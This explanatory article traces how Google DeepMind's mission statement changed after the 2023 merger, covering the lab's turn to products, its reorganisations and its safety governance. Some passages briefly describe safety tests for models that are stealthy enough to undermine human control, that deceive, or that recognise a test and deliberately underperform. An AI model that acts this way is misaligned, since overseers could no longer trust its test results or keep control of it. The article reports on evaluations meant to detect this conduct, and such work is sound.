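# Google DeepMind's Mission Statement: "Build AI Responsibly to Benefit Humanity"

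## How and when the wording changed

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models, was formed in April 2023, when Google merged two research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. Its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Before the merger, DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence".

Both groups were more than ten years old by then. DeepMind began in London in 2010 with the aim of building general AI systems, and Google bought it in 2014, accepting conditions on military use. The lab made its name with programs that learned to play games, including DQN, which learned 49 Atari games from the raw pixels on the screen, and AlphaGo, unveiled in 2015, which was the first program to defeat a world champion at Go. Its AlphaFold program, from 2020, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Google Brain started in 2011 inside X, Google's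 unit for speculative projects, to explore how modern AI could transform Google's products. Its researchers invented the Transformer, the neural network design behind almost all large language models, in 2017. Google DeepMind's online history of the two teams mentions only Google's own mission, to organise the world's information, in connection with Google Brain, which suggests that only DeepMind brought its own mission statement to the merger.

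### The versions

DeepMind never kept to a single wording of its mission. The earliest dated version is a two-step slogan about solving intelligence and then using it on everything else. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives this as the company's mission and cites Clemency Burton-Hill's February 2016 profile in *The Observer* of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive at the time. A softer variant heads an undated company profile on Escape the City, a job board. Hassabis used neither version in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), where he looked back on the company's first nine years and wrote that the mission had been about understanding and recreating intelligence.

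More formal wordings come from the annual accounts of DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company that Hassabis and his colleagues founded, now a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet. The accounts open with a strategic report on the business, where the directors state the mission. The three sets that matter most for the change are DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022; the 2024 report, which covers 2023; and the following report, which covers 2024. The short form of the present mission statement appears on the lab's website, for instance on the page for Google DeepMind's video *Finding humour in AI*.

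| Wording of the mission | Document | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else" | *The Observer*, by way of the EA Forum | February 2016 |
| "Solve intelligence. Use it to make the world a better place." | Profile on Escape the City | No date |
| "unlock answers to the world's biggest questions by understanding and recreating intelligence itself" | Blog post by Hassabis | 5 December 2019 |
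| "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity" | DeepMind, accounts for 2022 | 28 September 2023 |
| "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives" | DeepMind, accounts for 2023 | 24 September 2024 |
| The same | DeepMind, accounts for 2024 | 23 July 2025 |
| "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Website of Google DeepMind | Copy from September 2025 |

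Every version of the mission pairs a means with an end. In the older versions, the means was to solve intelligence or, in 2019, to understand and recreate it. The end varied more, from "everything else" to a better world to answers to big questions, and then to science and humanity in the directors' wording in the accounts. The present sentence keeps "benefit humanity" from the earlier mission but drops science, and it replaces solving intelligence with building AI. It also adds "responsibly", whereas no earlier version specifies how the lab should do its work. These are inferences from the wordings alone, and they can't establish what the people who chose them had in mind.

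### The annual accounts

The accounts are the best evidence for dating the change, because a director signs and dates each set and the mission appears in the same paragraph every year. The strategic reports for 2020 and 2021, both from well before the merger, give the earlier mission with small differences of wording. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, part of the official register of British companies, lists the 2020 accounts under 4 October 2021 and the 2021 accounts under 27 September 2022, with an amended set for 2021 a little over two weeks later.

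DeepMind's accounts for 2022 still give its mission as solving intelligence, although Valentine Bohan, one of the company's two directors at the time, signed them on 28 September 2023, five months after Google announced the merger. The accounts reached the public register on 10 October 2023, so the old wording was the latest on the register that autumn. The directors also wrote in them that nothing since the year end had significantly affected the company's operations.

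The old mission therefore still appeared in the September 2023 accounts, after the merger. But those accounts cover the year that ended in December 2022, when DeepMind was still a separate lab and the old mission was correct. Companies also commonly carry descriptive paragraphs forward from one year's accounts to the next with few changes. Either fact could explain the wording even if nobody at Google DeepMind still used "solve intelligence" to guide the work.

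The new sentence first appears in the accounts for 2023, which Bohan signed on 24 September 2024. The description of the company's specialism just before it also changed, from "the research and application of cutting edge machine learning" in the previous year's report to "AI systems development". A smaller change was from "Its mission is" to "The mission is". This may be an accident of drafting, but it fits the new arrangement, in which the mission belongs to a larger unit and the company is only one legal part of that unit.

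This time the directors mentioned the merger, reporting that teams from DeepMind and Google Brain had come together to speed up progress in AI. They called this an "internal alignment of priorities" that had no impact on the company's operations during the year. They gave no reason for the new mission and did not link it to the merger. The same half-page contains a new purpose, a new description of the business and an assurance that operations carried on as before. These are mostly compatible because the mission is the lab's, while the accounts cover a subsidiary, DeepMind Technologies Limited, whose business with its parent had not changed. Both before and after April 2023, the subsidiary sold research and development services to other companies in the group, which supplied all its turnover, and other Alphabet companies employed the people who did the work.

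The directors state the mission twice in each report, the second time under "Reputation, community, and environment", in a passage on their duties under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006. That section requires directors to promote the success of their company while having regard to, among other things, its effect on the community and the environment and its reputation for high standards of conduct. The mission is therefore part of the directors' account of how they met those duties. Alphabet also posts DeepMind's passage for 2023 and 2024 on its website, under the title *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, with the mission in identical words. None of this makes the mission a more reliable description of the lab. The auditor, Ernst & Young, checked the strategic report for consistency with the financial statements, but the mission contains no figures to compare with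 them.

The 2024 accounts, which Bohan signed on 23 July 2025, repeat the new wording unchanged. The 2025 accounts were due on 30 September 2026, according to CompTrack's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, a page that compiles data from the register. Searches have turned up no copy, but the company may still have met the deadline.

The mission in the company's official documents changed between 28 September 2023, when the directors were still using the old wording, and 24 September 2024, by which time they had adopted the new one.

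### The announcements of April 2023

Most of the new sentence's vocabulary is older than that. On 20 April 2023, Hassabis told DeepMind's staff about the merger in a message that the company published the same day as *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023). He described the job ahead as "Building ever more capable and general AI, safely and responsibly". He expected the new unit to deliver research and products that would "dramatically improve the lives of billions of people". He also referred to humanity, saying that AI would help solve the big challenges it faces.

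Hassabis's message about the merger contains neither the present sentence nor the earlier mission, "solve intelligence", and it never uses the word "mission". He kept the verb "solve", but applied it once to the challenges facing humanity and once to the hard scientific and engineering problems that stood between the lab and more general AI. The old slogan put solving intelligence first and everything else after it. In the message, the main task is to build AI, and solving problems is either a step towards that or a use for the result. The word "benefit" is also missing. That part of the present sentence has a precedent in the earlier mission, while "build" and "responsibly" have theirs in the language of the merger, so the sentence looks like a combination of the two. The lab may not have composed it that way, though, since these words are all common in the AI industry.

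A companion message from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, comes closer to the later mission by using "build" and "responsibly" in one phrase. In Pichai and Hassabis's *Google DeepMind*, Pichai explained that Google was creating the unit to help it "build more capable systems more safely and responsibly". He did not give the new unit its own mission. He mentioned a mission at the start and end of his message, but both times he seems to have meant Google's, and he described AI as the most significant way for Google to deliver on it.

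The description of the lab on Google DeepMind's website, in a copy from before Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, closely follows his message, even repeating the hard scientific and engineering challenges "of our time". Hassabis had listed four things that AI research and products could do: improve the lives of billions, transform industries, advance science and serve diverse communities. The website lists nearly the same four, but starts with science and ends with "improve billions of people's lives". The directors added exactly those five words to the end of the mission in the accounts. Whoever drafted the strategic report for 2023 most likely joined the mission to the last phrase of the lab's public description. However, the copy of the website is later than the accounts, so the website could have borrowed the phrase from the accounts, or both could have taken it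 from a third text. In any case, the longer form should not be treated as a separate mission. The description also still includes "advance science", which was dropped from the mission itself.

It is uncertain when Google DeepMind adopted the sentence. The accounts from September 2024 are the earliest dated document in the table that contains it, but directors would normally take a mission from the organisation rather than invent one for the accounts, so the lab had probably been using it for some time. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, also described the lab as working towards "how we build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" in an undated article by Google Cloud, Google's business for renting out computing power and AI models. The article describes Gemini as Google's largest and most capable model to date, and Google released the first Gemini model in December 2023,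 so the interview very likely took place after that. It could have taken place before or after Bohan signed the accounts.

No announcement or explanation of the change has been found. The two messages of 20 April 2023 don't contain one, and neither do the directors' strategic reports. The lab may have given a reason somewhere less prominent, such as a talk, a staff meeting or a page it has since rewritten, so its absence from these few documents is only weak evidence that there was none. Without an explanation from the lab, the connection between the merger and the new mission is an inference, though a reasonable one, based on the order of events and the words the mission statement shares with the April messages. A rewrite some months later for unrelated reasons, such as a new website, would fit the same evidence.

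### Where the old wording survives

The new mission statement has not replaced the old one everywhere. Google DeepMind's LinkedIn profile still gives the earlier mission of solving intelligence, and so does the metadata of the lab's home page in a copy from November 2026, more than three years after the merger. This metadata is descriptive text in the page's code that search engines can display but visitors do not see on the page. Someone might therefore read the old mission in search results before reaching a site that says the lab's mission is to build AI responsibly.

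The newer sentence replaced the earlier mission only on the accounts, where it appears in the same place. Elsewhere both remain in use, and the lab has left the earlier wording on a profile that job seekers are likely to read. The most likely cause is neglect, since text of this kind is easy to forget, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a policy.

What Hassabis has said is consistent with both readings. In August 2026 he became the lab's chair and handed its daily running to Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer. In Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026), he praised Kavukcuoglu for "championing GDM's mission from day one" but did not quote any version of the mission. The two had worked together for more than 13 years, most of them under the earlier mission. If "day one" meant the start of that time, Hassabis was talking about a single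 mission that has been worded in more than one way. If he meant the first day of the merged lab, the remark covers only the period since April 2023.

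## "Build AI": from a research aim to making products

To "solve intelligence" is to answer the scientific question of what intelligence is and how to produce it. Uses for the answer come later. To "build AI" is to make systems of a kind that already exists, so a lab can finish one this year and a better one the next, and put each to use immediately. Building can also continue for as long as anyone wants the result, whereas work on a problem ends once it is solved.

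The object of the verb also changes, from "intelligence" to "AI". Intelligence includes human intelligence, and Google DeepMind lists neuroscience among the fields the early lab drew on. The term "AI" covers only artificial systems, which engineers can build without fully understanding why they work.

The current mission omits "advance science", the first aim in the last version of the earlier mission. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, was in neither version. Both appear in the longer vision statement on the lab's website, where the lab writes that AI "and ultimately" AGI could drive one of the greatest transformations in history. Their absence from a six-word mission is therefore poor evidence that the lab has given up on either.

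Still, the new wording suits a product company better than the old wording did. The lab may have turned from research to products and changed its mission to match. This is an inference, since nobody at the lab has explained the wording, but there is a good deal of evidence to test it against.

### Signs of a turn to products

In the accounts for 2022, the directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited described its specialism as machine learning research and its application, "including" the research services it sold to the rest of the Alphabet group. A year later, they described it as developing AI systems "through" those services. Research, previously the specialism itself, had become part of a service to the rest of the group. The change from "including" to "through" is weak evidence for this, and the directors went back to "including" a few pages later in the same document. But they also replaced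 research with systems when they named the market in which they saw intense competition, and they added a new risk, that the group might fail to attract and keep the people needed to develop "cutting edge AI capabilities for group undertakings".

Google's executives presented the merger as a way to move faster. Without naming a competitor, Hassabis told staff that the work called for "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution", and announced that a vice-president of product would join his leadership team. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind in the AI race. The Next Web connected it with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 had reportedly led Google's managers to declare a "code red" over the search business. According to the same article, Google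 hoped the merged unit would turn science into products and services, since DeepMind's commercial impact had been less conspicuous than its research.

Alphabet began bringing DeepMind closer to its main business before the merger. In February 2023 it announced that it would stop reporting the lab under "Other Bets", its category for investments with less immediate impact. Alba and Love reported that it would instead count DeepMind among its corporate costs, because other Alphabet businesses were using the lab's technology.

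Hassabis later gave a more practical reason for the merger. Training frontier models such as Gemini takes "enormous compute power", and Google had to pool the two labs' compute, according to Fortune (2026). This explanation is compatible with competition from OpenAI also being a motive, because Google needed a competitive model quickly and had two teams using the same machines. A lab that wanted large models purely for research would also have reason to pool its compute.

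Two further changes brought the lab closer to Google's customers. In April 2024 Pichai, in *Building for our AI future*, moved all the teams that build models into Google DeepMind, to "scale our capacity to deliver capable AI for our users, partners and customers". Google's product divisions would get their models from one place, while a separate division, Google Research, kept foundational computer science. On 17 October 2024 Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*, announced that the team behind the Gemini app would also join the lab. He expected the move to improve feedback between the teams and get new models into the app sooner. From then on the lab ran a consumer product as well as supplying its model. The announcement came about three weeks after Bohan signed the first accounts with the new mission, so it cannot have prompted the wording, though the same change of direction may explain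 both.

The lab also became more careful about what it published. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The researchers found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in a product or give away a commercially valuable technique, according to Nolan's summary of the report in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). DeepMind answered that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. Such an embargo makes sense for a company with a product to protect, but it is harder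 to reconcile with a mission to advance science, which depends on other people reading the results.

A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This is the clearest support from anyone who worked there for reading "Build AI" as making products, and the engineer happened to use the same verb as the new mission. It is one person's view, although other current and former staff also described a lab organised more tightly around improving and selling Gemini.

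Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about Hassabis, is unusual in directly connecting the race with the mission. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), he said the "classic criticism" of Hassabis is that he is so consumed with winning that "it distorts DeepMind's mission". Mallaby was reporting other people's complaint, and added that such a drive is typical of successful founders. The complaint is about conduct, so it would apply under either wording of the mission.

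### What DeepMind was doing already

Once Google owned it, DeepMind was never purely a research institute. Under the earlier mission, other companies in the group paid it £1,365 million for research and development in 2021 and £1,081 million in 2022. Google also used the lab's results in products. For example, it used WaveNet, DeepMind's text-to-speech program, to give the Google Assistant a voice. Sifted reported a recollection that "the early premise" was to do research without worrying about money, but also that the company had been profitable since 2020, largely from sales within Alphabet.

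The payments rose 41 per cent to £1,527 million in 2023, the year of the merger. The figures don't measure how much of the work ended up in products, because a parent company can pay its subsidiary for basic research as well as for a chatbot. But they do show that DeepMind was already serving Google before the merger, however its directors described the business.

Building was not new either. DeepMind set out in 2010 to build general AI systems, which was the point of solving intelligence. The metadata of Google DeepMind's home page still contains the earlier mission, directly after the sentence "We research and build safe artificial intelligence systems." The lab has therefore described itself as a builder alongside the old mission. On this view, the new sentence only moved a familiar verb to the front, but it did drop the word "research."

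The directors said the merger had no impact on operations in 2023, but this is weaker evidence for continuity than it looks. The statement covers only the subsidiary and would be true even if every researcher had switched to working on Gemini. The same accounts show that academic donations and sponsorships rose from £9.9 million to £14.4 million, a small item that fits continuity better.

Google DeepMind also continued its scientific work. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and in early 2026 Hassabis was still presenting it to Fortune as proof of what AI could do for biology. AlphaFold dates from 2020, so its success is weak evidence of the lab's priorities since the merger. But Google DeepMind's website also lists work on weather forecasting, a model for mapping the planet and another that predicts the effects of variations in DNA, which suggests that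 science remained a substantial part of the lab's work.

The later moves of AlphaFold's researchers support both readings. By August 2026, 13 of the 29 named authors of the AlphaFold2 paper had left, according to Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks AI researchers' careers and shared its figures with Nolan. A month earlier, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors over the preceding year. Some went to projects related to Gemini. Others stayed in or close to science, moving to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

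Zeki's figures for the whole lab suggest that products have not simply driven out science. Over the previous 12 months, the lab gained expertise in machine learning for science and in robotics, which would be unlikely if it were closing down its science. It lost expertise in large language models, the technology behind Gemini. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2 per cent of leavers but only 15.6 per cent of joiners. That loss probably reflects the market more than the lab's own choices, because rivals were bidding hardest for these specialists. Zeki also worked from public information, which may miss some staff.

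The evidence best fits a shift in the balance of DeepMind's work. DeepMind built systems from the start and was working for Google well before the merger, but after 2023 the lab focused far more on one family of models and took charge of the product as well as the research. "Build AI" describes the lab after that shift better than "solve intelligence" does, and it doesn't exclude any of the earlier work.

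### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, a post he had held since the merger, to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He continued to head Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice-president in charge of the lab, reporting to Pichai, and nobody took over the title of chief executive. In messages to staff, Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research and the teams for the Gemini app and for developers, and Hassabis wrote that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. Hassabis also called the lab, whose earlier aim had been to "solve intelligence", "the AI engine room of Google".

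Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, left the same day with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is an investor. Dean said that outside a public company, the team could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

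Google was under pressure at the time. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed its June launch and was still unreleased. That same month, two prominent researchers had left for rivals. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Google did not attribute the reorganisation to the delays.

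Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes Kavukcuoglu's own memo, in which he wrote that "our mission to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity does not change". In the next sentence he gave his "primary focus" as a clear path to delivering the "ambitious Gemini roadmap as we progress toward AGI", and he later asked for "absolute intention and velocity". The lab's new head thus presented a line of products, leading eventually to AGI, as the way to carry out the mission. Under the earlier mission he would have needed to explain how a release schedule helps to solve intelligence, but he didn't need to explain how it helps to "build AI", because Gemini is the AI that the lab builds. The lab's priorities could therefore change considerably while the mission stayed the same.

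They may not have moved far that August. The Information argued that the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, cited two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking who said that the handover had been under way for at least a year and that nobody had forced him out. Kavukcuoglu had been Google's chief AI architect since June 2025, a post that Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, described as coordinating future products based on AI. If these accounts are right, the reorganisation mostly gave official titles to an existing arrangement.

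### The lab's independence

Whether DeepMind can still set its own course is hard to separate from what it makes, because its parent sells the product. According to Axios's report on Mallaby's book, Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman once tried to make the lab independent and got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the effort. Lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to let the lab go, Axios reported, but Google kept it.

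In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three anonymous DeepMind engineers thought that the reorganisation took this further. They said that without its own chief executive, the lab was losing some of its independence and being partly absorbed into Google, with power moving from London to the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". In *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, Constantin (2026) thought the shift to California mattered more than the change of titles.

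Google disputes this. A spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting to Mountain View, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

Part of the disagreement is about what independence means. Research autonomy could survive a good deal of administrative merging, and some took place. At a meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure, according to two of Cai's sources in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. The two leaders also assured staff that daily work would stay the same. "Separate leadership" is harder to defend, at least in a strict sense. Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View and still holds the Google post in which his task was to embed Gemini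 across the company's products. He also has the final say on the lab's major decisions, so he now both decides what it researches and answers for how Google uses the results.

Some evidence also supports the engineers' fears about research. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had spent months urging key staff to commit fully to Gemini, Cai reported. Some of the people under Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who left with him, had been unusually free to do research not directly connected to training Gemini. Google did not immediately tell them what would happen to their teams or projects.

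## "Responsibly": what the word commits the lab to

"Responsibly" is new in the current mission, and it is the only word there that limits how the lab may build AI. Much of what the mission rules out therefore depends on its meaning.

"Responsibly" was a familiar word at Google. Pichai and Hassabis both used it when they announced the merger in April 2023, and Google's executives also described the company's approach to AI as "bold and responsible" that year. The lab has its own phrase, "pioneering responsibly". *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024), a set of slides from September 2024, uses that phrase as a heading and divides responsibility into governance, research and impact. Bohan signed the first accounts with the new mission that same month, so it isn't clear from the slides whether the phrase or the mission came first. Both "bold and responsible" and "pioneering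 responsibly" combine responsibility with an ambition to be bold or to be first. The mission has the same structure, since "responsibly" applies to how the lab builds AI and not to whether it does.

The lab's longer texts often pair "responsibly" with "safely" or "safety", as in the title of a post on Google's newest generation of models, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In *Building AI that benefits humanity* (Mai, 2024), two of the lab's leaders explained the two ideas a little differently. Kavukcuoglu talked about safety as part of a model's design, comparing AI to aeroplanes and bridges, which engineers make safe from the start. Ibrahim, explaining the mission, talked more broadly about considering a technology's effects on society before and after its release. The AlphaFold team, for example, consulted bioethics experts and other outsiders about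 the likely impact of releasing the system.

"Responsibly" therefore seems to cover more than "safely", including bias and who gets access. It may also demand less. If an AI system causes a disaster, it wasn't safe, however careful its builders were, but they can still argue that they acted responsibly. In the home page's metadata, the lab promises "safe" systems in the sentence before the earlier mission, which is a claim about the result, while the new mission makes a claim about the lab's conduct. This is an inference from the wording, and nobody at the lab is known to have chosen "responsibly" over "safely" for this reason.

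### Who reviews the work

The lab's main internal check is its Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's public rules for its AI work. Ibrahim co-chairs the council with Helen King, the lab's vice-president for responsibility, according to a March 2026 copy of Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, works with it on extreme risks from powerful future systems.

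The lab describes the council's role as "advising and partnering with research and product teams". It does not claim that the council can stop a project, and it gives no example of one that the council stopped or changed. Advice can amount to a veto if the people in charge always take it, and a chief operating officer is senior enough to be heard. But outsiders cannot tell whether the council's advice is always taken. The council also judges projects by Google's principles, which the company rewrote in February 2025, so the meaning of "responsibly" can change without a change to the mission statement.

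Google has also changed its mind about where responsibility staff should work. In April 2024, Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams in Google Research into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was about to move some 90 people who assessed AI's risks and social effects out of the lab and into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Their work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarised the report. Some feared they would lose access to Gemini's developers and might then not know what to investigate. Several asked to join research teams staying in the lab, but Google refused.

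Google denied that its safety work would suffer. It said that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams together would give them more influence over models and products. That is possible, and a team outside the lab might find it easier to criticise the lab's models. But a division responsible for lobbying seems unlikely to give the team independence. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that staff were also worried about independence. The move is also hard to reconcile with the reason Pichai gave for the earlier one.

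### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's most specific commitments are in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers severe risks from the most capable models. The latest known version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. The framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. Some concern misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Others concern models that greatly speed up AI research or could replace any Google AI research team at about the same cost. Version 3.1 adds lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One applies to a model so stealthy and aware of its situation that Google can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. Before a new frontier model's first external release,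 Google tests how close it is to these levels, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. If the model crosses an "alert threshold", set a little before a critical level, staff analyse the risk and prepare a response plan. The plan usually involves protecting the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft and adding safeguards such as monitoring. A model that reaches a critical level also needs a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An unnamed "governance function" must accept that argument before a general release.

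### Signs of a real priority

There is a good case that "responsibly" describes something the lab cares about. Google (2025) counted more than 300 research papers on AI responsibility and safety, although that figure covers the whole company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a staff member at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the lab was the third frontier AI company to adopt a safety framework, in May 2024, and has revised it three times since. It adds that the third revision came with no press release, so publicity is unlikely to have been its main purpose. It calls this latest version a meaningful improvement, and particularly praises the tracked levels, which require action before a risk becomes severe, and the stronger protection against theft by insiders.

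The framework has also led Google to publish at least one finding it might have preferred to keep quiet. Google disclosed in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a short document on the model's abilities and limits, that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

Hassabis went further on 14 July 2026, while still chief executive, and called for outside scrutiny of the whole industry. In an essay, he proposed that the United States lead the creation of a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a non-profit that regulates American brokers, is funded by them and answers to a government agency. According to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026), the new body would test models for signs of deception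 and for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and would update its tests every quarter. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, while private companies would supply most of the computing power and technical staff.

Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, 30 days before a broad release, and the process could become mandatory later. Hassabis had discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and rival labs, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year. The month's wait would be a real drawback for Google, which merged two laboratories to move faster.

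Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the tests found a dangerous model. Hassabis had suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the risks became serious enough, but he did not explain how it would enforce one. A review before release would also miss a model that a company used only internally. The proposal is good evidence of what Hassabis believed but weaker evidence about the lab, because he handed over its day-to-day management three weeks later and the scheme's first stage would have been voluntary.

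### Why the word is hard to test

Nobody at Google has specified what would count as building AI irresponsibly. The lab could delay a model for a year or release it tomorrow and call either decision responsible. Publishing safety research doesn't show that a lab is acting responsibly, because it can still release a model too early.

The framework is much more precise than the mission, but its most important decisions also depend on Google's judgement. The residual risk has to be "acceptable", and Google writes that safeguards should be proportionate, "thus balancing safety with innovation". When judging the risk of misuse, Google may consider what other companies have released. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that releasing its own adds little danger. This is partly reasonable, because a safeguard achieves less when people can get the same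 help elsewhere. But it also means the standard can fall when competitors become careless, which may be one reason Hassabis wanted common rules.

In the framework's single paragraph on governance, Google writes that it has clearly assigned responsibility for assessing and reducing risks, but it names no person or committee. The GovAI author complained that the framework does not say "who can block a deployment" or what happens when internal teams disagree. The author also found the role of outside experts too vague, since Google promises to involve them only as needed. The framework also does not commit Google to publishing its test results by any particular date, and the best-documented dispute about the lab's conduct centred on the timing of publication.

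### The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and had still not published a safety report for it by 9 April, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Critics told Nolan and Kahn that this broke promises Google had made to the American government and at an international summit in 2024. Google said that the launch was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. The dispute was therefore partly about what counts as a release. If a promise applies only to finished products, a company can avoid it by calling a model unfinished while still making it available to the public.

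The documentation appeared between 9 April and July, in time for *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven companies by the Future of Life Institute, to assess it. The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, rated the level of detail in Google's reporting on the model's chemical and biological dangers as moderate. Google had given numerical results, compared them with those of other AI systems and to some extent with people, and classified the model under its framework. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 Opus was rated high and covered at least ten evaluations, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had published nothing comparable for its R1 model. Google's better showing than DeepSeek does not answer the complaint about timing.

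Sixty British parliamentarians took up that complaint in an open letter to Hassabis, which the campaign group PauseAI published on 29 August 2025. They accused the lab of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The signatories came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. According to TIME, they wrote that releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent" and objected that Google had not made clear whether the British government's AI Security Institute was among the outside testers. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 parliamentarians, so a few more seem to have signed later.

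The letter's signatories wanted Google to clarify its commitments on deployment and on cooperating with government testers, and to publish a specific timeline for its safety evaluations (summarised in MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*, 2025). Google denied breaking its commitments.

Both sides could claim the word "responsibly". Google could say that it had tested the model and published the results once the product was ready, and the parliamentarians could reply that users had gone weeks without the information. They had grounds for a complaint because Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024, which were separate from its mission. The parliamentarians' request for a timeline suggests that even those commitments left room for argument about timing. On the substance, the parliamentarians had the better case, because a safety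 report is most useful before the public starts using a model, and calling the launch experimental did not reduce the risk to users.

### Later releases

Google has published more about later models. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August 2025, four weeks before the letter, but the date is labelled "published/updated", so it may not be the first version's. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google produced both a model card and a separate report on how it had applied the framework.

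Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is broader still, with sections on training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch and testing by independent outsiders. It also covers whether the model could recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which would make reassuring results less trustworthy. Google issued the report in October, the same month as Dragan and Popa's post of the 13th. That compares well with the spring of 2025, when the public had nothing similar two weeks after launch.

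Google's next model soon followed. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as the company's strongest, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity. It became available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Under the framework, Google must retest a new version of an existing model if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. If Carbon counts as a new frontier model, Google must test it before general release regardless. Google decides which rule applies, and neither sets a deadline for publishing the results.

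## "To benefit humanity": the dispute over military work and who decides

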